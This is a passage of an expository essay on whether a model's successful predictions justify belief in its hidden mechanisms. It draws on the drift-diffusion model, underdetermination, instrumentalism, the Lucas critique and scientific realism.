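# Verifying Hidden Mechanisms Behind Successful Predictions

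## What a prediction tests and what it leaves untested

Many scientific models predict what a system will do and also describe the steps inside the system that lead to it. When such a prediction comes true, it is evidence that the model predicts well. Philosophers of science have argued for more than a century over whether it is also evidence that the model describes the steps correctly. The question is pressing when nobody has observed the steps, as is normally the case in psychology. Heathcote and Matzke (2022) write in *Winner takes all!* that the processes between stimulus and response "cannot be directly measured", and psychologists have to infer them from the responses. Here, an intermediate process is a step that a model posits between a system's input and output but that is not recorded in the data used to test the model.

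### A model of a two-way choice

Suppose a person looks at a screen, decides whether it has more white pixels or more black ones, and presses one of two keys. The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978 to explain performance in memory tasks, treats this decision as a running total. The screen supplies very noisy evidence for "white" and "black" from moment to moment, and a quantity x tracks the accumulated difference between the two. This total starts at 0 and wanders until it hits one of two bounds, and the bound it hits determines which key the person presses.

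The model needs three numbers. The drift v is the average rate at which x moves towards the correct answer. The bounds lie at +a (correct) and −a (wrong). The noise s sets the size of the random fluctuations: over a short interval dt, x changes by v·dt plus a random amount with mean 0 and variance s²·dt. Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give the standard results for any starting point. For a start at 0 they reduce to

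accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(va/s²)

With v = a = s = 1 and time in seconds, accuracy is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%, and the mean decision time is tanh(1), or about 0.76 seconds. The next two rows of the table change one number at a time, and the last two change all three together.

| v | a | s | Correct | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 s |
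| 2 | 1 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 s |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 s |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 88% | 0.76 s |

Doubling the drift, as an easier picture would, makes decisions faster and more accurate. Halving the distance to the bounds makes them faster but less accurate, which is how the model explains hurried decisions. Two people may therefore speed up for different reasons, and researchers can tell the reasons apart by looking at their errors. This is so useful that many researchers now treat the model more as a measuring instrument than as a theory. *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* lists applications from ageing and practice to the effect of alcohol on detecting movement, and *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence Accumulation Modeling* (Boag et al., 2025) presents the whole family of such models as a means of measuring hidden decision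 processes.

In each trial, the experimenter records only which key the person pressed and when. The recorded time is slightly longer than the time in the formula because it includes taking in the screen and moving the finger. The experimenter never sees x, the accumulating total, so it remains a conjecture as far as the key presses go. Neuroscientists have recorded brain activity that climbs in a similar way, but showing that this activity is x requires a further argument.

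### What the data can fix

The formulas still constrain the conjecture. Accuracy alone fixes va/s², which equals half the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. At 88% correct, the odds are about 7.4 to 1, their logarithm is 2, and va/s² is 1. The mean decision time would then give a/v, but the experimenter has only the mean response time, which includes an unknown delay for seeing and pressing. If that delay is constant, it doesn't affect the variance of the response times, so the experimenter can use the variance instead. With a start at 0 and k written for va/s², Srivastava and colleagues' formula for the variance is (s/v)⁴ · (k·tanh k − k²·sech² k). Accuracy gives k, and the variance then gives v/s. Together these determine the mean decision time, and the rest of the mean response time is the delay.

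This procedure gives only the ratios v/s and a/s. More key presses would not separate v, a and s, because doubling all three leaves every prediction unchanged, including the full distribution of times, as the fourth row of the table shows. A parameter or structure is identifiable if the specified kind of data would fix it uniquely, given the model's assumptions. Van Maanen and Miletić (2020), in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, call a model unidentifiable when two or more sets of parameters are equally likely to have generated the data and no other set is likelier.

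The failure is harmless here. After the doubling, evidence accumulates twice as fast and has twice as far to go, which no psychological theory would count as a different decision. Only the unit of x has changed, and that unit was arbitrary to begin with. Researchers choose it by setting s to 1 or to 0.1, and the worst result is usually extra bookkeeping. *Systematic Parameter Reviews in Cognitive Modeling*, which pooled published estimates, had to convert them all to s = 1 and dropped 25 articles because the value of s they used could not be determined.

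But a choice of unit can become an unnoticed claim about the mind. In *The overconstraint of response time models*, Donkin, Brown and Heathcote point out that setting the unit requires fixing one parameter in only one condition of an experiment, though researchers had always fixed it in every condition. In an experiment with five levels of contrast, setting s = 1 at every level assumes that a faint image produces exactly as much noise as a clear one, which may be false and which nobody had tested. When Donkin and colleagues reanalysed such an experiment with s fixed at one level only, the fit improved more than enough to justify the extra parameters, even under a strict penalty for complexity. Comparisons between people carry the same risk. Van Maanen and Miletić simulated participants in a related model of signal detection and found that a trait truly correlated with one parameter seemed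 to correlate mostly with another when they changed which parameter they held fixed.

The harmful kind of ambiguity, called mimicry, arises when two models posit different processes but make exactly the same predictions for a given kind of data. *On Cognitive Modeling and Other Minds*, by Gamboa, describes a rival to the drift-diffusion model in which the brain generates predictions about the stimulus, compares them with noisy input, and updates the probability of each answer by Bayes' rule until a decision policy settles the choice. Under certain assumptions about the parameters, the fitted settings of one model can be used to calculate settings for the other that yield the same choices and the same distributions of response times. Changing units does not turn one process into the other. The example shows that more than one process could produce 88% correct in 0.76 seconds, but it would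 take a proof to establish whether behaviour could ever distinguish such pairs of models.

### Models that describe a process and models that do not

Some successful formulas are phenomenological models, which summarise or predict behaviour without describing what produces it. Snell's law, for example, predicts the angle at which light bends on passing from air into water, but it doesn't explain why the light bends. A process model describes, step by step, how a system transforms input into output. Gamboa argues that this distinction is not easy to draw in psychology.

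His test case is the linear model of judgement. In 1960 the psychologist Paul Hoffman gave people nine facts about each of 100 persons, such as a high school rating and the mother's education, and had them judge each person's intelligence. A weighted sum of the facts predicted the judgements accurately, but Hoffman was careful to leave open whether people compute such sums. Some psychologists have argued that the sums do represent a mental process at some level of abstraction. Others have fitted similar data, sometimes better, with rules of thumb that use only a few of the facts.

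Philosophers have offered two ways to sort such cases, and Gamboa finds problems with both. The first is to check whether the model describes behaviour or a mechanism, but that seems to depend on what its users intend, and users of the linear model disagree. The second is to count a model as phenomenological if it fails to explain, but people also disagree about what counts as an explanation. Those who think that every explanation in the mind and brain sciences must describe a mechanism may classify the linear model differently from those who accept other kinds of explanation. Gamboa suspects that the deeper cause is that psychologists already think of the mind as something that computes. Any formula that fits a person's behaviour is then also a guess about what that person's mind is computing, whereas nobody thinks that light computes its angle.

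Working researchers, like the philosophers, disagree about what counts as a process model. Jarecki, Tan and Jenny (2020), in *A framework for building cognitive process models*, surveyed 62 psychologists and modellers about 116 models, asking which were process models. Agreement was 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 0.60 is the usual benchmark for good agreement. The paper proposes that a process model must both include an intermediate stage and make a process prediction, which is a prediction about the intermediate process, separate from the prediction of the final response. The priority heuristic, a model of how people choose between two gambles, shows why this requirement is useful. It has people check reasons in a fixed order and stop at the first decisive one, so it predicts both which gamble they choose and that they choose faster when they check fewer reasons. Jarecki and colleagues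 report that studies that supported its predictions about choices failed to support its predictions about the process.

Gamboa adopts this framework and counts every drift-diffusion model as a process model, with response times as its process predictions. That seems too generous. Jarecki and colleagues deny that every model built on a random walk is a process model, since in some applications the internal quantities are only estimated from the responses, and a drift rate used as a test score looks very much like such an estimate. They also allow the same measure to play different roles in different studies. Eye movements, for example, are process data in a study of decisions and output in a study of reading. A response time shows when the process ended but not what x was doing before then, and the Bayesian rival predicts the same times. Gamboa concludes only that a good fit to behaviour,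 including response times, is not by itself strong evidence for any particular process.

### Two kinds of underdetermination

Underdetermination occurs when the available evidence fits two or more incompatible theories equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes two problems that often go by this name.

Holist underdetermination concerns failed predictions. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that a hypothesis yields predictions only when combined with other assumptions, such as those about instruments and background conditions. When a prediction fails, at least one member of the group is wrong, but the failure doesn't show which one. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and gave up the assumption that there were only seven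 planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist. The error was in Newton's theory, which Einstein's replaced.

The drift-diffusion model has failed in a similar way. With a start at 0 and a constant drift, right and wrong answers should take equally long on average, but in real data they often do not. This could mean that people do not accumulate evidence to a bound. Ratcliff instead dropped the assumption that every trial is alike and let the drift and starting point vary between trials. Trials with a weak drift are slow and produce many of the errors, while trials that start near the wrong bound produce fast errors, so the extended model can fit errors that are slower or faster than correct answers. This variability may be real, as Neptune was, but the improved fit does not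 establish that, because a more flexible model would be expected to fit better even if the variability were not real.

Contrastive underdetermination concerns predictions that succeed. Evidence that confirms one theory may confirm a rival just as well, as choices and times do for the accumulating total and the Bayesian updater. Stanford (2023), in *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, insists that the challenge requires a second account of the hidden workings, not just disbelief in the first. The two problems also reinforce each other, because a theorist who may adjust any background assumption after a failure can make a losing rival fit the evidence as well as its competitor. The most important practical question is whether the tie is transient, a product of the evidence gathered so far, or permanent, so that no possible evidence would break it. Gamboa considers the ties left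 by model fit to be at most transient.

### Four senses of "unobservable"

Whether an investigator can break a tie between rival mechanisms depends on why the hidden step is unobservable, and there are four possible reasons. Some things are unobservable in principle. If Newton's mechanics is right, no experiment could reveal whether the solar system as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. Other things are unobservable with present instruments, as bacteria were before the microscope. Often a suitable instrument exists but the study did not use it. An experimenter who logs only key presses, for example, has no record of where the person looked but could easily collect one. Finally, a record may be complete but not understood. A researcher can record the value of every unit in an artificial neural network as it runs and still not know what process those values make up.

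The accumulating total, x, does not clearly belong to any one of these categories. A study of key presses does not record it. If the climbing activity that neuroscientists have measured is x, then laboratories have already recorded it, and the difficulty is interpreting the recordings. If that activity is something else, measuring x may require an instrument that has not been invented, or x may not exist.

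Philosophers and scientists have given three main answers to what the model's success shows about x. Instrumentalists judge a theory by its predictions, not by whether its claims about hidden things are true, so the drift-diffusion model only has to get the choices and response times right. Scientific realists hold that predictive success can justify belief in the hidden things a theory posits, so the right kind of success would justify believing that something in the person accumulates evidence. Mechanists hold that a model explains only if its parts and their relations correspond to parts and causal relations in the system, so someone has to find the accumulator and the bounds in the brain and show that the accumulator drives the decision when it reaches a bound.

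## The instrumentalist view: a model answers only for its predictions

An instrumentalist can use the drift-diffusion model while admitting that nobody knows whether people accumulate evidence to a bound. The view's defenders disagree about how to treat such hidden steps. The psychologist B. F. Skinner wanted to stop positing them, while the economist Milton Friedman accepted false ones if they gave good predictions. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen allows scientists to take hidden steps seriously without having to believe in them.

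### Duhem: theory as a classification of laws

The physicist Pierre Duhem gave the instrumentalist view its classic statement. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, he held that the "sole purpose" of a physical theory is to represent and classify experimental laws, and that the only way to judge it is to compare its consequences with those laws. On this account, a theory of light gathers Snell's law, the law of reflection and others under a few principles from which a physicist can derive them all, but it doesn't have to reveal what light is.

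Duhem, as Liston (2017) reconstructs his argument in *Duhem*, took explaining to mean stripping away appearances to show the reality underneath. A physicist who wants explanations therefore first needs a view of what reality is made of. Physicists never stopped disputing this. Some believed in atoms and others in continuous matter, and each side accused the other of positing absurd causes. No such view is enough to derive a physics, either. The followers of Descartes and Leibniz agreed that God's immutability keeps some quantity of motion constant, but Descartes's followers said it was mass times velocity and Leibniz's said it was mass times velocity squared. Each answer was consistent with its side's metaphysics, and only experiment could decide between them.

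Duhem also argued from history that mechanisms were proposed and then abandoned, while mathematical laws accumulated, with later theories keeping earlier ones as special cases. Siméon Poisson, for example, tried to derive the behaviour of elastic bodies from forces between particles, but got ratios that disagreed with experiment. When the British physicist Oliver Lodge filled a book on electricity with mechanical models, Duhem complained that he had found himself in a factory instead of "the tranquil and neatly ordered abode of reason" he had expected.

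But Duhem was only partly an instrumentalist. He thought that physics moves towards a "natural classification" that reflects a real order in nature, and Lugg (1990), in *Pierre Duhem's conception of natural classification*, argues that he meant this. The discovery of Neptune impressed Duhem because he didn't expect a merely artificial scheme to predict something new. Realists have since made this idea their main argument. His reading of history also misled him about atoms. He championed a theory of heat and chemistry without them, but most physicists accepted atoms within a few years of his main book of 1906. Liston concludes that the history of science gives little support to either side's large claims about where science is or should be heading.

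### Skinner: learning without hidden steps

Duhem worried about metaphysics, while Skinner (1950), in *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?*, worried about wasted work. He used "theory" to mean any explanation of an observed fact by events somewhere else, described in different terms and measured, if at all, in different dimensions. In the study of learning, these included changes in the nervous system, mental events such as expecting food, and purely conceptual quantities such as the strength of a habit. Skinner allowed that these events might occur and that other sciences might study them, but he denied that a science of behaviour needed them.

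His main complaint was that an intermediate step tends to postpone the explanation. If a rat presses a lever because it "expects" food, someone still has to explain the expectation, which is at least as hard as explaining the pressing. Psychologists are likely to forget this and feel they already have the answer. Theories also lead to experiments that are useful only for testing the theory, and most of that work is discarded when the theory is.

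Skinner thought psychologists invented hidden quantities because they lacked a good measure. One popular measure was the delay between a signal and a response. A trained pigeon waits with its head in position and pecks about a third of a second after the signal. When the experimenter stops rewarding it, the most common delay stays the same, though some pecks come earlier and others later, often because the bird is doing something else. An average over many readings can then show the delay getting steadily longer, as if a hidden bond between signal and response were weakening, although no individual bird changes continuously. The rate of pecking, by contrast, rises smoothly in a single bird as it learns and falls when rewards stop. Once he had this measure, Skinner saw little further use for the bond.

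He also gave an example of a mistaken account that could be corrected by observing behaviour, without looking inside the animal. A pigeon saw a red or green sample key, pecked it, and then chose between a red and a green side key. It had learned to choose the matching colour, and when rewards became less frequent it still made matching responses at a high rate. But it now pecked only when the sample was red, so it had a preference for red and was not matching at all.

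This is good advice for a field with poor measures, but it doesn't show that knowledge of the steps is impossible or useless. Skinner wrote that doing without theories altogether might be too much to expect. He also allowed for a later kind of theory, a formal summary of the data in as few terms as possible, which is close to Duhem's classification. He thought psychology was not ready for it because any equation covering all the relevant variables would contain so many arbitrary constants that a good fit would mean little.

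### Friedman: false assumptions that work

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, did not object to hidden steps, even false ones. Critics of economics complained that firms don't calculate the way textbooks assume. Friedman replied that "the only relevant test of the *validity* of a hypothesis" is to compare its predictions with experience.

Friedman began with the formula s = ½gt², which gives the distance a body falls in a vacuum. Air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch, and the only way to judge whether that is close enough to zero is to drop something and compare its fall with the formula's prediction. The formula works for a compact ball dropped from a roof but fails badly for a feather. Since the pressure is the same in both cases, measuring it would not show when to use the formula. Friedman concluded that a theory's assumptions are never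 exactly true and that only its predictions can show whether the assumptions are true enough for the purpose.

The billiard player is the best-known example. An observer could predict an expert's shots very well by supposing that the player knows the mathematics of colliding balls, estimates every angle by eye and calculates at lightning speed. Nobody thinks players do this. The hypothesis works because players must reach roughly the same results by some means to be experts. Friedman gave a similar reason why firms behave "as if" they were maximising their expected returns. Whether habit, chance or something else drives a firm's decisions, the firm tends to prosper when they come close to the profitable choice and to lose resources when they don't. He thought asking businessmen how they set prices was about as useful as asking very old people why they had lived so long.

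This selection argument is stronger than the general claim about assumptions because it explains why many different processes should produce the same behaviour. But it does not support the prediction where competition is weak or conditions have just changed, because selection will not have eliminated other behaviour.

Friedman also conceded that what counts as an assumption depends on what the investigator wants to know. Some industries used "basing-point" pricing, in which sellers calculated freight from an agreed location regardless of where the goods came from. An economist who wants to predict prices may assume that the firms are trying to extend their monopoly power, and judge that assumption by how well it predicts them. A prosecutor wants to know whether the firms conspired, and looks for letters and memoranda. Success in predicting prices doesn't guarantee success in predicting the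 conspiracy. By the same reasoning, when a psychologist wants to know how people decide, a model that fits their choices must also predict the process by which they make them.

### Craig's theorem and the theoretician's dilemma

If only predictions matter, it seems possible to keep them and drop the hidden things. Friedman noticed this in another of his examples, the hypothesis that leaves arrange themselves as if each were trying to get the most sunlight. A long list of rules about slopes, shade and neighbouring trees would give the same predictions without mentioning what leaves seek. He preferred the hypothesis only because it was shorter. In 1953 the American logician William Craig proved that any theory that meets certain formal conditions can be replaced in this way.

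A toy theory might have two axioms: whatever attracts iron filings is magnetic, and whatever is magnetic deflects a compass needle. "Magnetic" is the theoretical word, and the other terms describe things people can see. The theory implies that whatever attracts filings deflects a needle, and that sentence doesn't contain the word "magnetic". Craig's method finds all such sentences for much richer theories.

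1. Divide the theory's vocabulary into observational and theoretical words.
2. Have a machine derive the consequences of the axioms one after another. The list never ends, but every consequence appears on it eventually.
3. Cross out every sentence that contains a theoretical word. The remaining sentences, A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, are exactly the theory's observational consequences.
4. Turn them into axioms. A proper set of axioms needs a test that settles, in a finite time, whether a given sentence belongs to it. The list in step 3 provides no such test, because a sentence missing from the first million entries might still turn up later. So replace A₂ with "A₂ and A₂", A₃ with "A₃ and A₃ and A₃", and so on. The nth axiom now has at least n symbols, which means that a sentence of 50 symbols can only be among the first 50 axioms. The machine writes those out and checks.

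Since "A and A" is true exactly when A is, the new theory has the same observational consequences as the old one but contains no theoretical words.

The philosopher Carl Hempel turned this possibility into a dilemma, which Mapping Ignorance's *On theory and observation (1)* (2022) reprints. Theoretical terms are meant to connect observations with one another. If they succeed, a law that links the observations directly could do the same job, so the terms are unnecessary. If they fail, they are certainly unnecessary.

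One reply is that Craig's replacement is useless in practice. It generally has infinitely many axioms, most of them trivial, and nobody can write them down without using the original theory. The instrumentalist can accept all this, because it is only a reason to keep the theory as a tool, not to believe it.

A more damaging reply concerns inductive reasoning, in which the evidence makes a conclusion probable without guaranteeing it. Hempel gives an example in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*. Suppose "white phosphorus" is the theoretical term, and the theory holds that white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine and ether, burns the skin, and catches fire at about 30°C. A chemist who finds a substance with the first few properties will conclude that it is probably white phosphorus, predict that it will catch fire at about 30°C, and keep it cool. But the theory doesn't imply that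 everything with those first few properties catches fire at that temperature, because other substances might share them. Its only observational consequences are logical truths, so Craig's method would keep nothing of value, and the chemist would have no basis for the prediction without the theoretical term.

Hempel therefore rejected the dilemma's first half, arguing that terms that serve their purpose can still be needed, because their purpose is not just to yield deductions. He also came to doubt the picture of theories behind the essay. Lutz's *On Hempel on Hempel* quotes his 1969 description of it as "not strictly untenable" but misleading in several respects.

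### Van Fraassen: take the theory literally, but don't believe all of it

Van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) revived the view without trying to remove anything from science. He called his version constructive empiricism and held that science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that their claims about observable things and events are true. Accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing to work within it, but doesn't require believing that it is true.

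Many older instrumentalists reinterpreted talk of hidden things. They might treat "electron" as shorthand for a white streak in a cloud chamber, or treat sentences about electrons as rules for calculation that were neither true nor false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains that van Fraassen instead reads such sentences literally, as realists do. On this reading, a theory that posits electrons is true only if electrons exist. But a scientist can accept the theory, and use it to answer questions and design experiments, while remaining agnostic about electrons. Since the theoretical words can stay, van Fraassen doesn't need Craig's theorem to remove them.

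Van Fraassen argues from caution. Believing that a theory is empirically adequate is already risky, because it means believing that the theory is right about every observable event, including those that nobody has observed or ever will. Believing that the theory is true is riskier still, and he argues that accepting the first risk does not oblige anyone to accept the second. His claim is about what science aims at, and he allows that a person may rationally believe that a theory is true.

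The philosopher Gideon Rosen asked why a cautious person should believe even that a theory is empirically adequate, since all the current evidence fits equally well with the more modest claim that it has been adequate so far. If we may go beyond the evidence in our beliefs about future observations, we need some other reason not to do so about hidden things. Defenders answer that belief in empirical adequacy is the weakest attitude that still makes sense of what scientists do. That is plausible for someone planning the next experiment, who has to expect something of it. But this answer bases the limit on belief on an account of scientific practice rather than on the evidence.

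Van Fraassen also counts as observable only what people can detect unaided, a definition few psychologists would choose. On his view, a biologist at a microscope sees an image and not a cell. Likewise, recording from neurons wouldn't make the drift-diffusion model's accumulating total x observable. The researcher would observe a trace on a screen, and could accept that the trace comes from accumulating evidence without believing it. A person's eye movements, however, are observable even in a study that never recorded them. Most practical disputes about hidden steps concern things that instruments might detect, and constructive empiricism gives no special reason to think those disputes are hopeless.

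### Models of judgement and models of what the mind computes

Paul Hoffman expressed this caution when he called the weighted sums that predicted people's judgements of intelligence "paramorphic" representations. The word comes from mineralogy, where two minerals can share a chemical composition but differ in crystal structure. Likewise, a weighted sum may give the same judgements as a person without sharing the structure of the person's thinking. According to Gamboa, later psychologists typically write that people judge "as if" they used such a sum, and nobody has proposed how the brain would compute it.

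The sums can still be informative. In a 2020 experiment that Gamboa describes, Luan, Schooler and Tan found that people judged the monetary value of objects more accurately when they saw the facts one at a time than when they saw them all together. An analysis based on linear models attributed most of the improvement to greater consistency in people's judgements. This is useful to anyone designing a form or an interview, whether or not people reach their judgements by adding up the facts. Some researchers are now similarly pragmatic about explanations of artificial neural networks.

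Bayesian models of the mind often involve a more ambitious claim with a similar restriction. They start from a task, such as guessing how long something will last, and calculate the best answer by combining prior knowledge with new evidence. Many researchers who build them follow the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated what a system computes, and why, from the steps it uses. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (2006), Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people questions such as how long a man of a given age would live, or how much money a film would make given its takings so far. For most topics, the median answer was close to the one Bayes' rule gives when the prior comes from real statistics.

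That result doesn't show that each person applies Bayes' rule to a full set of statistics. Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei (2008) simulated people who each remembered only a few cases and used a simple rule to choose among them. The group's combined answers looked much like the Bayesian ones. This may not count against a model that concerns only what the mind computes, but the two accounts differ over what any individual knows, which is a psychological question.

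Matt Jones and Bradley Love made the general objection in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011). They compared purely rational models to behaviourism, because both leave out the processes and representations between stimulus and response. They also argued that the models are less constrained than they look. The modeller chooses the possible hypotheses and the prior, often without measuring the environment the mind is supposed to have adapted to, and can adjust them until the optimal answer matches what people do. The fit may then reflect the choice of prior more than people's rationality. Jones and Love wanted researchers to keep using Bayesian methods, but to test the priors and hypotheses as claims about the mind.

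Nick Chater, Noah Goodman, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues replied in the same journal, in *The Imaginary Fundamentalists*, that hardly anyone held the view being criticised. They argued that Bayesian researchers already studied how minds and brains might approximate the ideal calculations, and that an account of what the mind computes helps to narrow the search for how it does so. This is a fair defence of the research programme, but not an instrumentalist one, because if evidence about memory or neurons can count for or against a Bayesian account, the account is being judged on more than how well it predicts people's responses. The objection still applies to any model whose only support is that it fits those responses with a conveniently chosen prior.

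### Predicting a system after it has changed

A model can also predict well for years and then fail when someone acts on its predictions. Robert Lucas made this point about economics in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Governments were using models fitted to past data to compare new policies. Lucas argued that people's behaviour depends on the policies they expect, so a new policy can change the relationships the modellers had measured.

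A simplified version of his argument about inflation shows how. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation is what people expected, and falls by half a point for every point of unexpected inflation. For years inflation has varied around 2%, and people have expected 2%. An economist who plots the data finds a line:

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

The line correctly predicts 4% unemployment in a year when inflation happens to reach 4%. The government then decides to hold inflation at 6%, for which the line predicts 3% unemployment. But people learn to expect 6%, so inflation no longer surprises them, and unemployment returns to 5%. More data from the old period would have made the economist more confident in the line without revealing the problem.

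John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, drew a broader distinction in posts on the forum LessWrong in 2019, including *Gears vs Behavior* and *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments*. A behavioural or "black-box" model relates a system's inputs to its outputs. A gears-level model also describes the parts inside, so an investigator can show it is wrong by examining those parts, even if its outputs were right. Wentworth compares the choice to solving a maze. Someone who needs a single route can find one by trial and error. Learning where the walls are takes longer, but the knowledge remains useful when the start and the exit move. A gears-level model is therefore an investment, and it may not be worth the effort for someone who will face the problem only once.

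The instrumentalist can reply that the economist's line failed Friedman's test as well as Lucas's, because Friedman had already written that economics should predict "the consequences of any change in circumstances". A model that handles the new policy is better because it predicts more, and the instrumentalist doesn't have to claim that it is also true. Lucas's own remedy fits Friedman's approach. He favoured models in which people forecast as if they understood the economy, which is hardly a realistic description of how they think. To predict the effect of the 6% policy, a model has to account for how expectations respond to policy, but it doesn't have to describe the way people form them.

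The reply is logically sound, but it is less helpful to the government, which has to choose a model before the new data exist. Friedman's leaf hypothesis treats leaves as if they could move at once to the sunniest positions. If a gardener turns a potted tree around, the hypothesis predicts that the new sunny side will be dense immediately. If leaves simply grow better in sunlight, the change will take much longer. The two hypotheses can make the same predictions about where the leaves are dense as long as nobody moves the tree.

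Friedman preferred the growth hypothesis because it belonged to a more general theory that had survived tests on many other phenomena. He called such support indirect evidence and said its weight depends on how closely related the phenomena are. Experiments on how leaves grow are closely related to the gardener's case, and they are also evidence about the hidden step. An instrumentalist can use these experiments to choose a hypothesis without believing it is true, but can't dismiss them as irrelevant to prediction.

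## The realist view: success is evidence for the hidden parts

Realists explain a model's successful predictions by arguing that the model is probably right about at least some of the things nobody can see, whereas instrumentalists don't have to explain the success. It is hard to say which kinds of success justify the realist explanation, and which parts of a successful theory they support.

### The no-miracles argument

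The American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the main argument its name in 1975, when he wrote that realism "is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Physicists have used theories about electrons to predict some measurements to about ten decimal places. This success is unsurprising if electrons exist and behave roughly as the theories claim, but it is an enormous coincidence if nothing like an electron exists. Putnam's argument is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than any available alternative. Astronomers reasoned this way when they inferred an eighth planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and realists see no reason to trust such reasoning about planets but not about electrons.

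Van Fraassen denied that success needs this explanation. Scientists discard theories that predict badly, so the ones they keep predict well, just as surviving species are well adapted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* replies that this may explain why scientists hold successful theories, but not why a particular theory succeeds. Similarly, auditions explain why a choir contains only good singers, but not why any of them can sing.

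Other critics object that the argument ignores base rates. Suppose a medical test detects every case of a disease but also gives a positive result for one healthy person in ten. If 10 people in 1,000 have the disease, the test will be positive for all 10 of them and for 99 of the 990 healthy people. Only 10 of the 109 people with positive results, or about 9%, are ill. Likewise, if 10 theories in 1,000 are roughly true, and one false theory in ten predicts well, most successful theories are false. Nobody knows what proportion of theories are true, so nobody can calculate how likely a successful one is to be true. The philosopher John Worrall thinks this objection fails because it misrepresents Putnam's argument as a calculation of probabilities.

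### Why risky predictions count for more

The same arithmetic suggests that harder tests strengthen the argument. Suppose 10 in 1,000 theories are still true, but the test is so hard that only one false theory in 1,000 would pass it by luck. About one of the 990 false theories then passes, along with the 10 true ones, so about 91% of the theories that pass are true.

Realists therefore tend to rely on novel predictions, which are predictions of results that the theorist did not use to build the theory. Someone who already knows a result can adjust a theory until it fits, so fitting the result is not much of an achievement. When Ratcliff let the drift and starting point vary between trials, for example, he already knew that errors could be slower or faster than correct answers.

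How much a prediction rules out also matters. The psychologist Paul Meehl spent much of his career criticising his field for making predictions that were too easy. Meehl (1990) contrasted strong theories, which predict a number, with weak ones, which predict only that one group will score higher than another or that two measures will correlate. Two groups almost never have exactly the same average, so a guess about which will score higher is right about half the time. If half of all false theories pass a test, 495 of the 990 false ones pass along with the 10 true ones, and a theory that passes has only a 2% chance of being true, up from 1% before the test. A prediction that people's decisions will take 0.23 seconds on average is far riskier, as long as the modeller sets v, a and s beforehand.

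### Names for regularities and claims about hidden things

A theory's success can support belief in a hidden thing only if the thing's existence is part of the theory. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) complained that psychologists were often unclear about this. They proposed using "intervening variable" for a term that is only shorthand for observed relations, and "hypothetical construct" for a term that is meant to refer to something beyond them.

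Their example of an intervening variable was habit strength, a quantity that the psychologist Clark Hull used in his theory of learning. Hull calculated it from four things an experimenter can measure: the number of rewards, their size, the delay before they arrive, and the interval between signal and response. With all but the number of rewards held constant, his formula reduces to

habit strength = m · (1 − e^(−iN))

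where N is the number of rewards, m is the highest value that habit strength can reach, and i sets how quickly it rises. If m is 100 and i is 0.1, habit strength is 63 after 10 rewards and 86 after 20. Asking whether habit strength exists then amounts to asking whether responses depend on rewards as the formula claims. If they do, nobody can accept the data and reject habit strength. The choice of what to name is also largely a matter of convenience. MacCorquodale and Meehl counted 15 equivalent ways to divide Hull's full formula into intervening variables.

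The molecules of a gas, by contrast, are hypothetical constructs. If a gas consists of tiny particles that bounce off one another and the walls of their container, a physicist can derive the law that pressure times volume is constant at a fixed temperature. But nobody can derive the particles from the law, because the derivation uses the mass and speed of a single molecule, and neither can be calculated from pressures and volumes alone. The law could therefore be true even if molecules did not exist. MacCorquodale and Meehl borrowed the phrase "surplus meaning" from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach for what a term like "molecule" adds to the observed facts.

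MacCorquodale and Meehl warned that theorists often add surplus meaning without noticing. Psychoanalysts might introduce "libido" as a general name for sexual needs, but they went on to explain symptoms by saying that libido flows, meets a dam and turns into anxiety. MacCorquodale and Meehl pointed out that the nervous system has no pipes for it to flow through. Researchers can make the same mistake with the drift-diffusion model. They can use v/s as a test score without claiming that anything accumulates, but they do make that claim when they explain a slow answer by saying that the evidence built up slowly.

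### Testing a construct that no single measure captures

Many psychological constructs have no single measure that could settle whether a test detects them. Anxious people may have sweaty palms, for instance, but anxiety is not sweating. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed testing such constructs through a "nomological network", a set of laws connecting constructs to one another and to things people can observe. A test has construct validity to the extent that the evidence supports reading its scores as a measure of the construct.

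Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies in their example find that the scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, and 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt their thinking. A theory of anxiety can explain both results. The scores are also almost unrelated to social class and career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

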